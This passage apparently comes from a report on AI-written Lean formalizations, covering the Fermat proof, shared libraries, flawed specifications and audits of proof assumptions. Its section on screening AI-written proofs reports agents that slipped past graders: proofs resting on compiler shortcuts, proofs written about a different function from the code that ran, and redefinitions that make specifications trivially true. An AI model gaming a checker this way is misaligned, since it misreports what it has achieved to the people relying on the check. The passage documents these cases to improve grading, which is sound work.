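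Avigad and colleagues argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They therefore expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value. In September, Buzzard had told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were now robust enough to build on, citing the many layers of the Fermat formalization. The two judgments are compatible because the agents built successfully on their own earlier layers, while mathematicians outside the project need code that is more general and easier to read and maintain.

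A one-off proof tends to be less general than a library because it has to cover only the cases it uses. On the fourth day, for example, an agent discovered that a lemma about a broad class of elliptic curves depended on Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months. It then found a shortcut that worked for the Frey curve, which is all a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs, but not for the whole class. The project's versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles are all restricted in this way, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

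The code is also hard to read. Its helper lemmas have machine-generated names, and Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because the comments mixed mathematics with notes about managing the project. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two in Mathlib.

Large formalizations need ongoing maintenance because Lean and Mathlib change frequently. Updating the Fermat code from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26 percent of the proof files. About 19 percent, or 5,672 files, needed individual repairs. When 300 files contain the same lemma, one change in Mathlib can break all 300 copies. No equivalent figure exists for a well-organized library of this size, so it is unclear how much of the repair work better organization would have avoided.

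### Tau Ceti and other shared collections

Tau Ceti is an attempt to have AI systems write a library that others can reuse. People write and review roadmaps that set out which mathematics to include, and AI agents write all the code. Other AI agents review the code using human-written rules on matters such as generality, naming, documentation and reuse of existing results. Contributors can register what they plan to work on, so that agents don't duplicate it.

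Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and tries to keep up with its changes. Every hour, a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib and proposes an update if none is already in progress. Agents repair any code that the new version breaks, and the project merges the update only after it passes tests and review. Tau Ceti does not submit its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it.

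The project's documentation describes these rules but not how well they work, and it gives no duplication rate to compare with the Fermat code's. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman discusses Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's proposal for a library with the opposite policy. The library, called "merely true", would accept any proved result, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. It would be easier to fill, but its contents could be as hard to reuse as the Fermat code.

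Axiom, an AI company, used Tau Ceti in a major project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti from more than 900 files. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, so anyone who uses the statement has to load about 45 times as much code as the definitions take up. Whether those definitions are correct is a question of faithfulness, which the next section discusses.

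de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, gives the sizes of several code bases as of October 2026. The table adds Axiom's own figure for a library it released in November.

| Code base | Lines of Lean | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | Library |
| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million | Library |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (first run) | Over 13 million | One theorem |
| Stacks Project | About 16 million | Library |
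| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Over 50 million | One theorem |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a code base contains. For example, the two Fermat proofs establish the same theorem, but one is seven times as long as the other.

The Stacks Project is a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the Lean version as the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics. Every result in the original has a permanent tag, and Axiom links each Lean definition and theorem to the corresponding tag. This should make the library much easier to search than one with machine-generated names. Other researchers have had only a month to build on it, so there is little evidence yet of how reusable it is.

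Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* organizes AI-written formalizations by research paper. Its website has a catalog of papers and a separate section called PaperLib. Readers can compare a paper's statements with their Lean versions and trace the definitions behind them. Lean's kernel has checked the code, which contains no placeholders. According to the site, however, people still need to verify the statements, including those of major theorems that the papers cite.

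### Limits of memory, time and checking

Most computers cannot check a proof of this size. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat code, his machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, although it has only about five times as many lines. Moving between files in Lean was also slow, so Anthropic supplied web pages that made the proof easier to explore.

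Part of the extra time may come from proofs that need a lot of computation. Lean normally stops a computation that exceeds a default limit, but about 11,700 files in the Fermat project override it. Some allow up to 2,000 times the default, and others remove the limit. Mathlib changes the limit in only five places.

A library can distribute compiled files so that its users don't have to compile it themselves. Tau Ceti does this because compiling it from source takes hours. But someone still has to compile the code first, and a user who wants an independent check has to run one on the whole proof.

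De Moura, Lean's chief architect, warns that the current way of rechecking proofs with external kernels does not scale to developments as large as these. Anthropic did manage to recheck the Fermat code with nanoda, an independent kernel slightly modified to run faster, and nanoda accepted every definition and theorem. To make such checks practical, de Moura wants a more compact export format for proofs and external checkers that can process a project incrementally instead of starting again each time.

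Some members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines. A full build of the Fermat code takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores. At the same rate per line, a billion lines would take about 18 days.

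## Audits of specifications and formal statements

A proof can pass every recheck and still prove a different theorem from the one people had in mind. Audits have found many formal statements and specifications with this problem. In one benchmark of verified programs, half of the human-written specifications had errors.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose a programmer wants a verified program `f` that sorts lists of whole numbers, and writes this specification:

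```
∀ xs, Sorted (f xs)
```

For every input list `xs`, the output must be in order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The proof is trivial. The specification needs a second requirement that connects the output to the input, but two natural choices still let a wrong program through:

| Added requirement | Program that meets the specification |
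|---|---|
| The output is as long as the input | Returns that many zeros |
| The output contains the same numbers as the input | Sorts but drops repeats, so `[2, 1, 2]` becomes `[1, 2]` |
| The output is a permutation of the input | Must really sort |

The last version is the right one:

```
∀ xs, Sorted (f xs) ∧ Permutation (f xs) xs
```

For lists of numbers, this allows exactly one output for each input, but it sets no limit on running time. If the program sorted records by date instead, records with the same date could come out in any order, which may or may not suit the user.

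A specification can also be too strong. If `Sorted` required each number to be larger than the one before, no program could meet the specification for the input `[2, 2]`.

On the Xena blog, Buzzard gives an example from mathematics. This line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it. Lean compiles the faulty version without an error because a false statement can still be well-formed.

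The Fermat error is much easier to discover than the sorting error. The Fermat statement is false, so nobody can prove it, and an agent that tried would probably soon find the counterexample. It is easy to prove that a program meets the weak sorting specification, so attempting the proof doesn't reveal the error.

### Research theorems and their Lean versions

Sometimes the intended theorem is missing from the code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the theorems have code, but in around 38 cases the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

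OpenAI did not claim that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. But a reader seeing Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result. The count also does not show whether the other 250 or so statements are faithful. Buzzard has no reason to expect problems with them, but notes that nobody has yet done the checks for many of the papers.

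A formal theorem statement can seem right but depend on definitions that are too long to check easily. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that fit none of the infinite families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib.

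Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is correct, but the proof is better evidence against some errors than others. If a mistake in a definition removed a real simple group from the list, the claim that every simple group is on the list would be false and so unprovable. But if a definition was too broad and added extra groups to the list, the claim would be weaker and could still be proved.

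Questions posed by Paul Erdős show how a result can depend on exact wording. The agent in the Google DeepMind study resolved nine formal statements from seven of Erdős's problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, it unambiguously resolved four of the seven. For problem 741, the answer depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved one reading and proved another, and a third remains open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138.

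The nine statements came from Google DeepMind's public collection of research problems written in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the collection has 7,559 statements and that contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, meaning formal statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. At least 83 percent of these arose in translating an accurate informal statement into Lean. The 291 fixes don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many misformalizations remain.

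Sometimes the error is in the original problem. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f has infinitely many values f(n) that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. If some prime raised to that power divides every value of f, the answer is no. Attempts to formalize the problem exposed the need to exclude this case, along with other missing conditions, and led to a corrected informal question.

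A proof can still establish the intended result when the formal statement contains an error. The Lean version of problem 124 at first contained an unintended hypothesis. The AI prover Aristotle solved it without using that hypothesis, so its proof also covered the intended problem.

### Error rates in verification benchmarks

Benchmarks for verified programming provide better error rates because auditors can check every specification. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications by hand for 161 small programming problems in *CLEVER*. Writing each specification took 25 minutes on average, and a colleague's review took another 15. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) assembled 189 similar problems in *VERINA*, and at least two members of the team reviewed each problem.

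Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, identified 16 faulty specifications in Verina and reported 18 problems in CLEVER, one of which was a bug in a program rather than a specification. Most of the faulty specifications were too weak.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, later found many more errors in CLEVER, affecting 80 of its 161 human-written specifications. They used three AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from the problem's description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the human-written one. If the two differed, the agent had to argue either that one was wrong or that both were reasonable. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

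| Benchmark | Auditors | Main method | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Feng and colleagues | Testing and equivalence proofs | 16 of 189 |
| CLEVER | Feng and colleagues | Testing | 18 of 161 |
| CLEVER | Sosso and colleagues | Agents comparing specifications | 80 of 161 |

Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 had errors in how the author expressed an idea in Lean. The most common error was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might be meant to apply only if the list is nonempty. If the author writes that the list is nonempty *and* the result is its largest number, the specification also requires every input list to be nonempty, which no program can guarantee. Another 12 had errors involving the order in which Lean applies logical symbols.

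These errors did not stop agents from producing valid proofs. Sosso and colleagues asked three agents to write programs and prove that the programs met CLEVER's specifications. The agent running Claude succeeded on 104 problems, 34 of which had flawed specifications. The proportion was similar for the other two agents, so roughly a third of the accepted proofs established something other than what the benchmark's developers intended. The programs may still have been correct, since a correct program can also satisfy a specification that is too weak.

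Proving a program correct is an unreliable way to find a bad specification. It exposed only about half of the flawed specifications and was more likely to miss those that were too weak.

### Proving that a specification is faulty

Some faults are themselves provable. The Vero benchmark includes an audit mechanism that lets an agent submit a proof that the task is impossible instead of a solution. In Vero, each specification S is a condition on an arbitrary implementation f, so an agent can reason about all possible programs at once. Ye and colleagues accept three kinds of proof, where R is the benchmark's own reference code:

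```
(1)  ¬ (S₁(R) ∧ S₂(R) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(R))

(2)  ¬ ∃ f, S(f)                        for some specification S

(3)  ∃ f, S(f)                          for each S in some set T
     but  ¬ ∃ f, (S(f) for every S in T)
```

Condition 1 means that the reference code breaks at least one specification. Condition 2 means that no program could satisfy a particular specification, such as one requiring a sorting function's output to be both strictly increasing and a permutation of the input. Condition 3 means that a program could satisfy each specification separately but not all of them together. For example, a program can return a permutation of its input or a list without repeats, but it can't do both when the input is `[2, 2]`.

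Two specifications contradicted each other in a Vero repository that decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text. One required a function to accept the character `=` as padding. The other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of `9` and `A`, including `=`. Human reviewers had missed the contradiction. GPT-5.5 proved it, and Ye and colleagues then exempted `=` from the second rule.

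The audit found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, and Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 before the evaluation. Eighteen resulted from mistranslated definitions and 17 from missing conditions. Three of those 17 involved a database whose specifications were meant to hold for any way of comparing keys. GPT-5.5 refuted them using an absurd comparison that gave the same answer for every pair of keys.

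Repaired specifications also need checking. Four specifications for bitmasks, which are sequences of on-off switches, failed when a sequence was too long for its count to fit in a 64-bit number. The first fix was also wrong, and a second AI auditor rejected it. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference code satisfied the final versions, rather than only confirming that the old counterexamples no longer worked.

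Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 30, with 25 found by both. If the two had searched independently and all defects were equally easy to find, this overlap would imply a total of about 40 (33 × 30 / 25), so only one or two would remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, since both agents are likely to find the same easy defects.

The audit also can't detect a specification that is too weak. "The output is sorted" passes all three conditions because some programs satisfy it and it contradicts nothing. Ye and colleagues therefore still relied on people to review what each specification meant.

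Provers can help audit formal statements in mathematics too. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and other systems on its collection of conjectures, looking for both proofs and disproofs. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations, where the formal statement doesn't match the intended conjecture, so an unexpectedly easy solution to an open problem is a reason to recheck the statement.

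### Comparing independent specifications

If two authors formalize the same description separately and their specifications are provably equivalent, it is unlikely that one of them made a careless slip. CLEVER uses this idea to score models. A model writes a specification without seeing the human-written one, then has to prove that the two are equivalent. In 2025, the best systems that Thakur and colleagues tested completed the whole task, which also requires writing a verified program, for one of the 161 problems. An agent running Claude has since completed 59.

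The audit by Sosso and colleagues shows that the score greatly understates how well current agents write specifications. The table counts a problem as solved if the agent succeeded in either of two runs.

| Model | Valid specifications, of 161 | Proved equivalent to the human version, of 161 | Proved equivalent where the human version was sound, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 61 |
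| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 44 |

A specification counts as valid here if the agent judged it a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable, but an agent that misunderstood a problem might overlook its own mistake. The figures for valid specifications are therefore less certain than those for equivalence, which Lean checked.

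Even where the human version was sound, Claude's specifications often failed to match it. Many descriptions have more than one reasonable reading, usually because they don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. For 13 problems, none of Claude's specifications matched a sound reference. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading helped little. It wrote 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 of them matched.

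Feng and colleagues generated specifications for 188 Verina problems, and an AI prover showed that 150 were equivalent to the human versions. They examined the other 38 by hand and judged only five of the generated specifications to be wrong or too strict. In 16 cases, the fault was in the human version. A failed equivalence proof is therefore useful mainly as a sign that someone should examine both specifications.

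A successful one can also mislead. If both authors make the same mistake, their specifications will agree. CLEVER's definition of equivalence has a further gap. It requires that, for every program f,

```
(∀ x, P(f, x))  ↔  (∀ x, Q(f, x))
```

where P and Q are the two specifications and x is the input. If no program can satisfy P and none can satisfy Q, both sides are false for every f, and the two specifications count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They recommend comparing P and Q separately for each input, or requiring a program that satisfies each specification.

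### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested much like a program. Feng and colleagues start with an example input and its correct output, then make three checks:

1. The specification allows the input.
2. It accepts the correct output.
3. It rejects every other output.

To test the third point, their software tries random outputs and small alterations of the correct one. It flips true to false, changes a number slightly, or deletes an element from a list. With the input `[3, 1, 2]`, deleting an element from the correct output can give `[1, 2]`. The specification "the output is sorted" accepts this wrong output, so it is too weak.

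One of their own examples failed in the same way. The task was to decide whether an array is a rotated sorted array. The draft specification required that *if* the program returns true, the array has this property, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. The test changed a correct answer from true to false, and the specification still accepted it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the error. A tester can also add a bug to correct code, instead of changing its output, and check whether the specification still accepts the program.

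To score a model's specification, Verina's evaluator first tries to prove that the specification agrees with the human-written one, and uses tests if it finds no proof. One problem is to remove the element at position k from an array. With positions numbered from zero, k must be smaller than the array's size. If a model's specification requires k to be smaller than the size minus one, a test that removes the last element of a five-element array reveals the mistake. If it allows k to equal the size, a test with k = 5 on the same array reveals the mistake. In 2025, Ye and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, got 52.3 percent of specifications right on this measure.

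Testing is cheap, but its detection rate varies widely:

| Specifications tested | Known defects | Found by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Verina's human-written ones | 16 | 13 |
| AI-written ones for Verina that a model judge had approved | 7 | 2 |
| CLEVER's human-written ones | 80 | At most 17 |

The tests on Verina took nine minutes on a laptop, while the equivalence proofs took about eight hours. The last row combines the two audits of CLEVER, on the assumption that all 17 faulty specifications Feng and colleagues found were among the 80.

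Tests miss an error if none of the examples trigger it. For example, three of the AI-written specifications had an unwarranted restriction that mattered only in unusual cases, and all the test examples satisfied it. The third check also assumes that each input has only one correct output. A specification for finding any route through a maze should accept many answers, so the check would raise false alarms.

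Mathematical definitions can be tested too. More than a third of the statements in Google DeepMind's collection are simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Failing to prove an obvious special case may reveal a mistake before anyone works on the open problem.

### Reading the statement

No automatic method can fully replace comparing a formal statement with the original wording. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIPROVER* that this comparison requires a judge. They cite ShadowBench, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, on which the best agent produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8 percent of the statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2 percent.

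How well an agent formalizes theorems depends heavily on its tools and instructions. On a benchmark that Jana and colleagues built from advanced theorems, Claude Code produced a semantically correct formalization within four attempts for 41.9 percent of the problems. When it also used their AIProver system, it did so for 79.8 percent.

Another way to check a formal statement is to have a model translate it back into prose, then compare the result with the original prose. The model should not see the original, or it may just repeat it, and it has to translate the symbols rather than guess from the theorem's name. For example, a careless translation of Buzzard's false statement as "Fermat's Last Theorem" would omit that the numbers can be zero. Because language models can miss the same errors, agreement between them is weaker evidence than a proof or a counterexample. In Feng and colleagues'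 experiment, a model judge had approved all seven of the faulty AI-written specifications.

Liehr and colleagues recommend that mathematicians learn to read Lean statements themselves, which takes far less time than learning to write proofs. They practiced with a game in which a language model gave them two translations of a theorem, and they had to find the subtle error in one of them.

Human review alone is not enough, since reviewers had approved the faulty specifications in CLEVER, Verina and Vero. It works better when the reviewer knows the subject and the statement is short. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, reviewed each of the 18 statements that an AI system had formalized.

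It also helps to fix the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, its Lean proof used a statement already in Google DeepMind's public collection, with only minor technical changes. Outsiders could therefore inspect the statement in advance, and OpenAI could not have changed the statement's meaning to suit the proof.

### Does a specification make trust easier?

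Supporters of formal verification argue that it greatly reduces how much people have to trust. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura argues that people need to trust only Lean's kernel to trust a proof. A reader can then concentrate on the statement.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalize some of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as a real success, but not as evidence that the software is now correct. If an AI system writes a simplified model of a program and proves something about the model, the program may still behave differently.

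Readers of a machine-checked proof still have to check the formal statement, and how much work they save depends on how long the statement is compared with the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they can check one line and the Mathlib definitions behind it instead of 13 million lines of proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, they have to check about 5,600 lines, which is a lot of work but still a small fraction of the whole.

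The saving is much smaller for simple programs. In Verina, the median specification has four lines and the median program has nine, but the longest specification is longer than the longest program. Someone who can read code may find a nine-line program easier to check than four lines of formal logic. The errors in CLEVER show that even a short specification can be hard to get right.

Another advantage of an explicit specification, though, is that other people and programs can examine it, which they can't do with a requirement that exists only in a programmer's head. Every audit in this section was possible because someone had written down exactly what the proof was supposed to establish. The auditors could search for counterexamples, prove that two requirements conflicted, or compare separate versions. Once the auditors had found a mistake, the developers could correct it for every later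 program.

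## Audits of the assumptions behind accepted proofs

A theorem can mean what its author intended and still depend on something false. Lean can list some of a proof's assumptions in seconds. Others appear only in the theorem's statement, and assumptions about compilers and hardware may not appear in the files.

### Where assumptions sit

An auditor has to look in several places:

| Assumption | Example | How to find it |
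|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "n is positive" | Read the theorem and the definitions it uses |
| Placeholder | `sorry` in an imported lemma | Run `#print axioms` |
| Added axiom | A statement the author simply declares true | Run `#print axioms` to get its name, then read it |
| Borrowed theorem | A published result with no formal proof yet | Run `#print axioms` if it is an axiom; otherwise read the hypotheses |
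| Belief about the system | "The compiler works correctly" | Read the developers' documentation, if they wrote the belief down |

An author can often choose where to put an assumption. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It implies that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 leaves an even number greater than 2. An author who has no proof of the conjecture can write it as a definition and then take it as given in three ways:

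```
def Goldbach : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q

theorem goldbach : Goldbach := sorry       -- placeholder
axiom goldbach : Goldbach                  -- added axiom
theorem three_primes (h : Goldbach) : …    -- hypothesis
```

Lean accepts the short argument about odd numbers in every version, but `#print axioms three_primes` lists different axioms for each. With the placeholder, the list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind every `sorry`, but does not identify the unfinished lemma. With the added axiom, it includes `goldbach`, and a reader has to look up what that axiom states. With the hypothesis, it includes nothing unusual, because the proof is a complete proof that *if* Goldbach's conjecture is true, the result about odd numbers follows.

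Hypotheses are harder to spot when an author puts them inside a definition. For example, a theorem about all "good" graphs looks unconditional even if the definition of "good" includes the disputed claim.

Lean cannot check whether a statement adds assumptions that the original theorem lacks, so Jana and colleagues designed AIProver's training rewards to favor a correct statement over a complete proof. A correct statement with an unfinished proof receives a reward of 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for a complete proof of a statement with the wrong meaning.

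### Theorems that are true but empty

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows:

```
theorem empty (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : n = n + 1 := by
  omega
```

A theorem that assumes a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5 never applies, because no such number exists. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is still true, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, proves it from the contradiction. Checking which axioms the proof uses does not reveal the problem, because the proof needs no unusual axiom.

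Real contradictions can be much harder to see, like the one between two of Vero's rules for a Base64 decoder. The agents had to satisfy both rules, which was impossible. If a theorem instead took both rules as hypotheses, the contradiction would make it easy to prove. An agent could prove that every decoder following the two rules is perfectly secure, and the kernel would accept the proof.

A simple safeguard is to give an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. The example should also be typical, since hypotheses may be consistent but hold only in trivial cases, such as the empty list.

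Correcting a specification can create the same risk, because the correction often adds a hypothesis. Ye and colleagues repaired three of Vero's database specifications by limiting them to comparisons that obey basic laws, such as reporting two keys as equal only when they are. They repaired three others, about combining bitmasks, by requiring both masks to have the same length. Proving that the reference code satisfies a corrected specification does not show that the added conditions can ever hold, since any code satisfies a requirement that never applies. Here the conditions clearly can hold; for example, two masks can have the same length.

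Contradictory axioms do more damage than contradictory hypotheses. A hypothesis affects only its own theorem and any later results that use that theorem, and anyone who applies the theorem must prove the hypothesis. An axiom is available to every proof in the file and in any file that imports it, and nobody has to justify it again.

### Megatheorems

Research papers rely on many published theorems that no one has formalized, and formalizing one of them may take far more work than the paper itself. Google DeepMind's Formal Papers, the collection of AI-written formalizations discussed earlier, therefore uses "megatheorems", which Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* describes as known results that the project adds as axioms because its library has no formal proof of them. A paper's own theorem is then conditional on the megatheorems it uses. The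 project records these in the paper's metadata so that readers can audit them, and Google DeepMind's website has a separate ledger of megatheorems.

This is more open than leaving a `sorry` in the middle of a file. A reader can see which results the proof assumes, and Lean has checked the steps from those results to the conclusion.

People still have to check the wording, because an error in a megatheorem can be worse than the same error in the theorem a paper sets out to prove. For example, Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem does not exclude zero. It is harmless as a goal, since nobody can prove it, but if it were assumed as an axiom, it would imply that 0³ + 0³ is not equal to 0³. Lean can refute that by calculation, and an agent could use the contradiction to prove any statement. A careful agent might never do so, but one that searches for whatever the checker accepts could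 find the contradiction by accident.

Before accepting a megatheorem as an axiom, a project could have an AI prover try to derive a contradiction from it, much as provers already look for disproofs of Google DeepMind's conjectures. Even if the prover found no contradiction, the wording could still be wrong. An axiom that claims slightly more than the published theorem could be false without any prover finding a counterexample, or true but unsupported by the literature.

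Writing borrowed theorems as hypotheses would show them to everyone who reads the final statement. But if the proof borrows a dozen results, that statement would become much longer, and each later theorem would have to repeat them. Declaring them as axioms keeps the statements short, but readers have to run `#print axioms` or consult the metadata to find them.

Formalization can also reveal assumptions that a paper's author never stated. According to Radar Digital, Google DeepMind advises that a discrepancy between a paper and its Lean version may come from an implicit assumption, a convention of the field or a mistake by the AI system, rather than an error in the paper. For example, an author may write "ring" throughout and expect readers to know that it means a commutative ring.

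### Screening AI-written proofs

Developers of AI provers generally ban placeholders and new axioms, because an agent could otherwise complete any task by assuming the answer. They enforce the ban at different points; Kan and colleagues, for instance, screen each of Aria's edits before it takes effect.

Ye and colleagues inspect the finished proofs instead. After a Vero project compiles, their grader runs `#print axioms` on every theorem it scores and compares the result with a list of permitted axioms. The standard list contains only the three axioms of Lean's logic. Benchmark curators can add others for a repository, but the published benchmark records any additions.

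Checking edits stops a forbidden shortcut early, so the agent can spend its remaining attempts on a real proof. Checking the finished proof is more thorough because Lean traces every axiom it depends on, including any in imported files, whereas a search of the edited text can find only the constructs that the search's developers thought to ban.

The allowlist led the grader to reject 368 results in Vero, about 1.7 percent of the total across all agents and modes. The most common cause was `native_decide`, a legitimate Lean tactic that proves a claim by compiling a program and running it. In a repository for Base58, which writes data using 58 characters, GPT-5.5 had to prove that converting any of the 58 digits to its character and back returns the original digit. The claim is true, and the tactic tested all 58 cases, but the kernel did not check them, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler.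 Lean records that dependence as an axiom, which is not on the allowlist. Assumptions about compilers rarely appear in the output of `#print axioms`, but this one does because the proof uses the compiler.

Ye and colleagues report that 14 percent of the Vero specifications that the strongest agent, GPT-5.5 with extra-high reasoning effort, failed to prove were "rejected as cheating". Their explanation implies that these include proofs that relied on the compiler. In code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 had 28 specifications from the Base58 repository rejected for this reason. That would be about three-fifths of the rejections if the 14 percent covers only that mode (about 48 specifications), or about a quarter if it covers both modes (about 102). The figure therefore measures how often the grader rejected a shortcut, and overstates how often the agent tried to deceive it.

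AI auditors also took such shortcuts. Vero's auditors identified 38 faulty specifications, but the proofs for three of them failed the axiom check, and Ye and colleagues had to reconstruct those proofs before counting them as evidence.

Some ways of cheating don't show up in the axiom list. An agent can add definitions that change what a standard operation means, so that a specification becomes trivially true. It can also make the proof cover one function while the compiled program runs another. Vero's grader checks for such additions with fixed rules and uses a language model to judge less clear cases.

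Ordinary testing may not reveal that a proof is about a different function from the one that runs. During Vero's development, an agent submitted a shortest-path program whose output matched the reference code on all 20,440 test graphs. The program was a real shortest-path algorithm, but the proofs were about another function and established nothing about the code that ran. Ye and colleagues changed the grader to reject every submission of this kind, because a stronger specification would not have prevented it.

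### The software and hardware around a proof

No command can list everything a verified program needs from its compiler, operating system and hardware. Studies from before AI provers suggest that verified systems tend to fail at their boundaries with such components. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca and colleagues, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. In 2011, random testing of the C compiler CompCert similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

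The developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel with proofs in Isabelle, publish a list of what their proofs take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these items:

| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and start it in a valid state |
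| Hardware | The machine works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they do not affect its behavior |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel |
| Information channels | The model includes every route by which secrets could leak |

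The last assumption applies only to the proof of confidentiality, and the developers know it is false. Their model leaves out timing, so a program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof still rules out leaks through the kernel's own storage.

According to the list, the proof of how the kernel uses virtual memory is also less certain than the rest. The developers assume that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and they justify this by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. But Isabelle can't check whether they have included every necessary condition, so they could have left one out.

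Publishing a proof's assumptions makes it possible to remove some of them later. The original proof of the seL4 kernel, presented in Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers can now use automatic tools to prove that the compiled kernel matches its C code, though only on some processors and with certain compiler settings. This replaces trust in the compiler with trust in the tools, and the developers acknowledge that two of them, including Z3, provide less assurance than Isabelle.

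The proof process also prevents developers from overlooking C code. As a developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, every function in the main C file has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel. If anything is missing, the proof fails. However, the file's contents depend on the processor and other build options, so a kernel built for an unsupported processor may contain code that the proof does not cover.

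### Fuzzing lean-zip

The compression library lean-zip shows how verification can leave gaps when nothing forces developers to account for every function. Ten AI agents wrote the library in Lean and proved parts of it correct. One main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to provoke failures. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the test wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and executed the code nearly 106 million times. It also wrote 48 test files based on known flaws in older compression software.

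The tests found two bugs:

- **A denial-of-service flaw in the archive parser.** The parser reads the size of a compressed file from the archive and requests that much memory without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The archive parser had no theorems at all, even in the original library.
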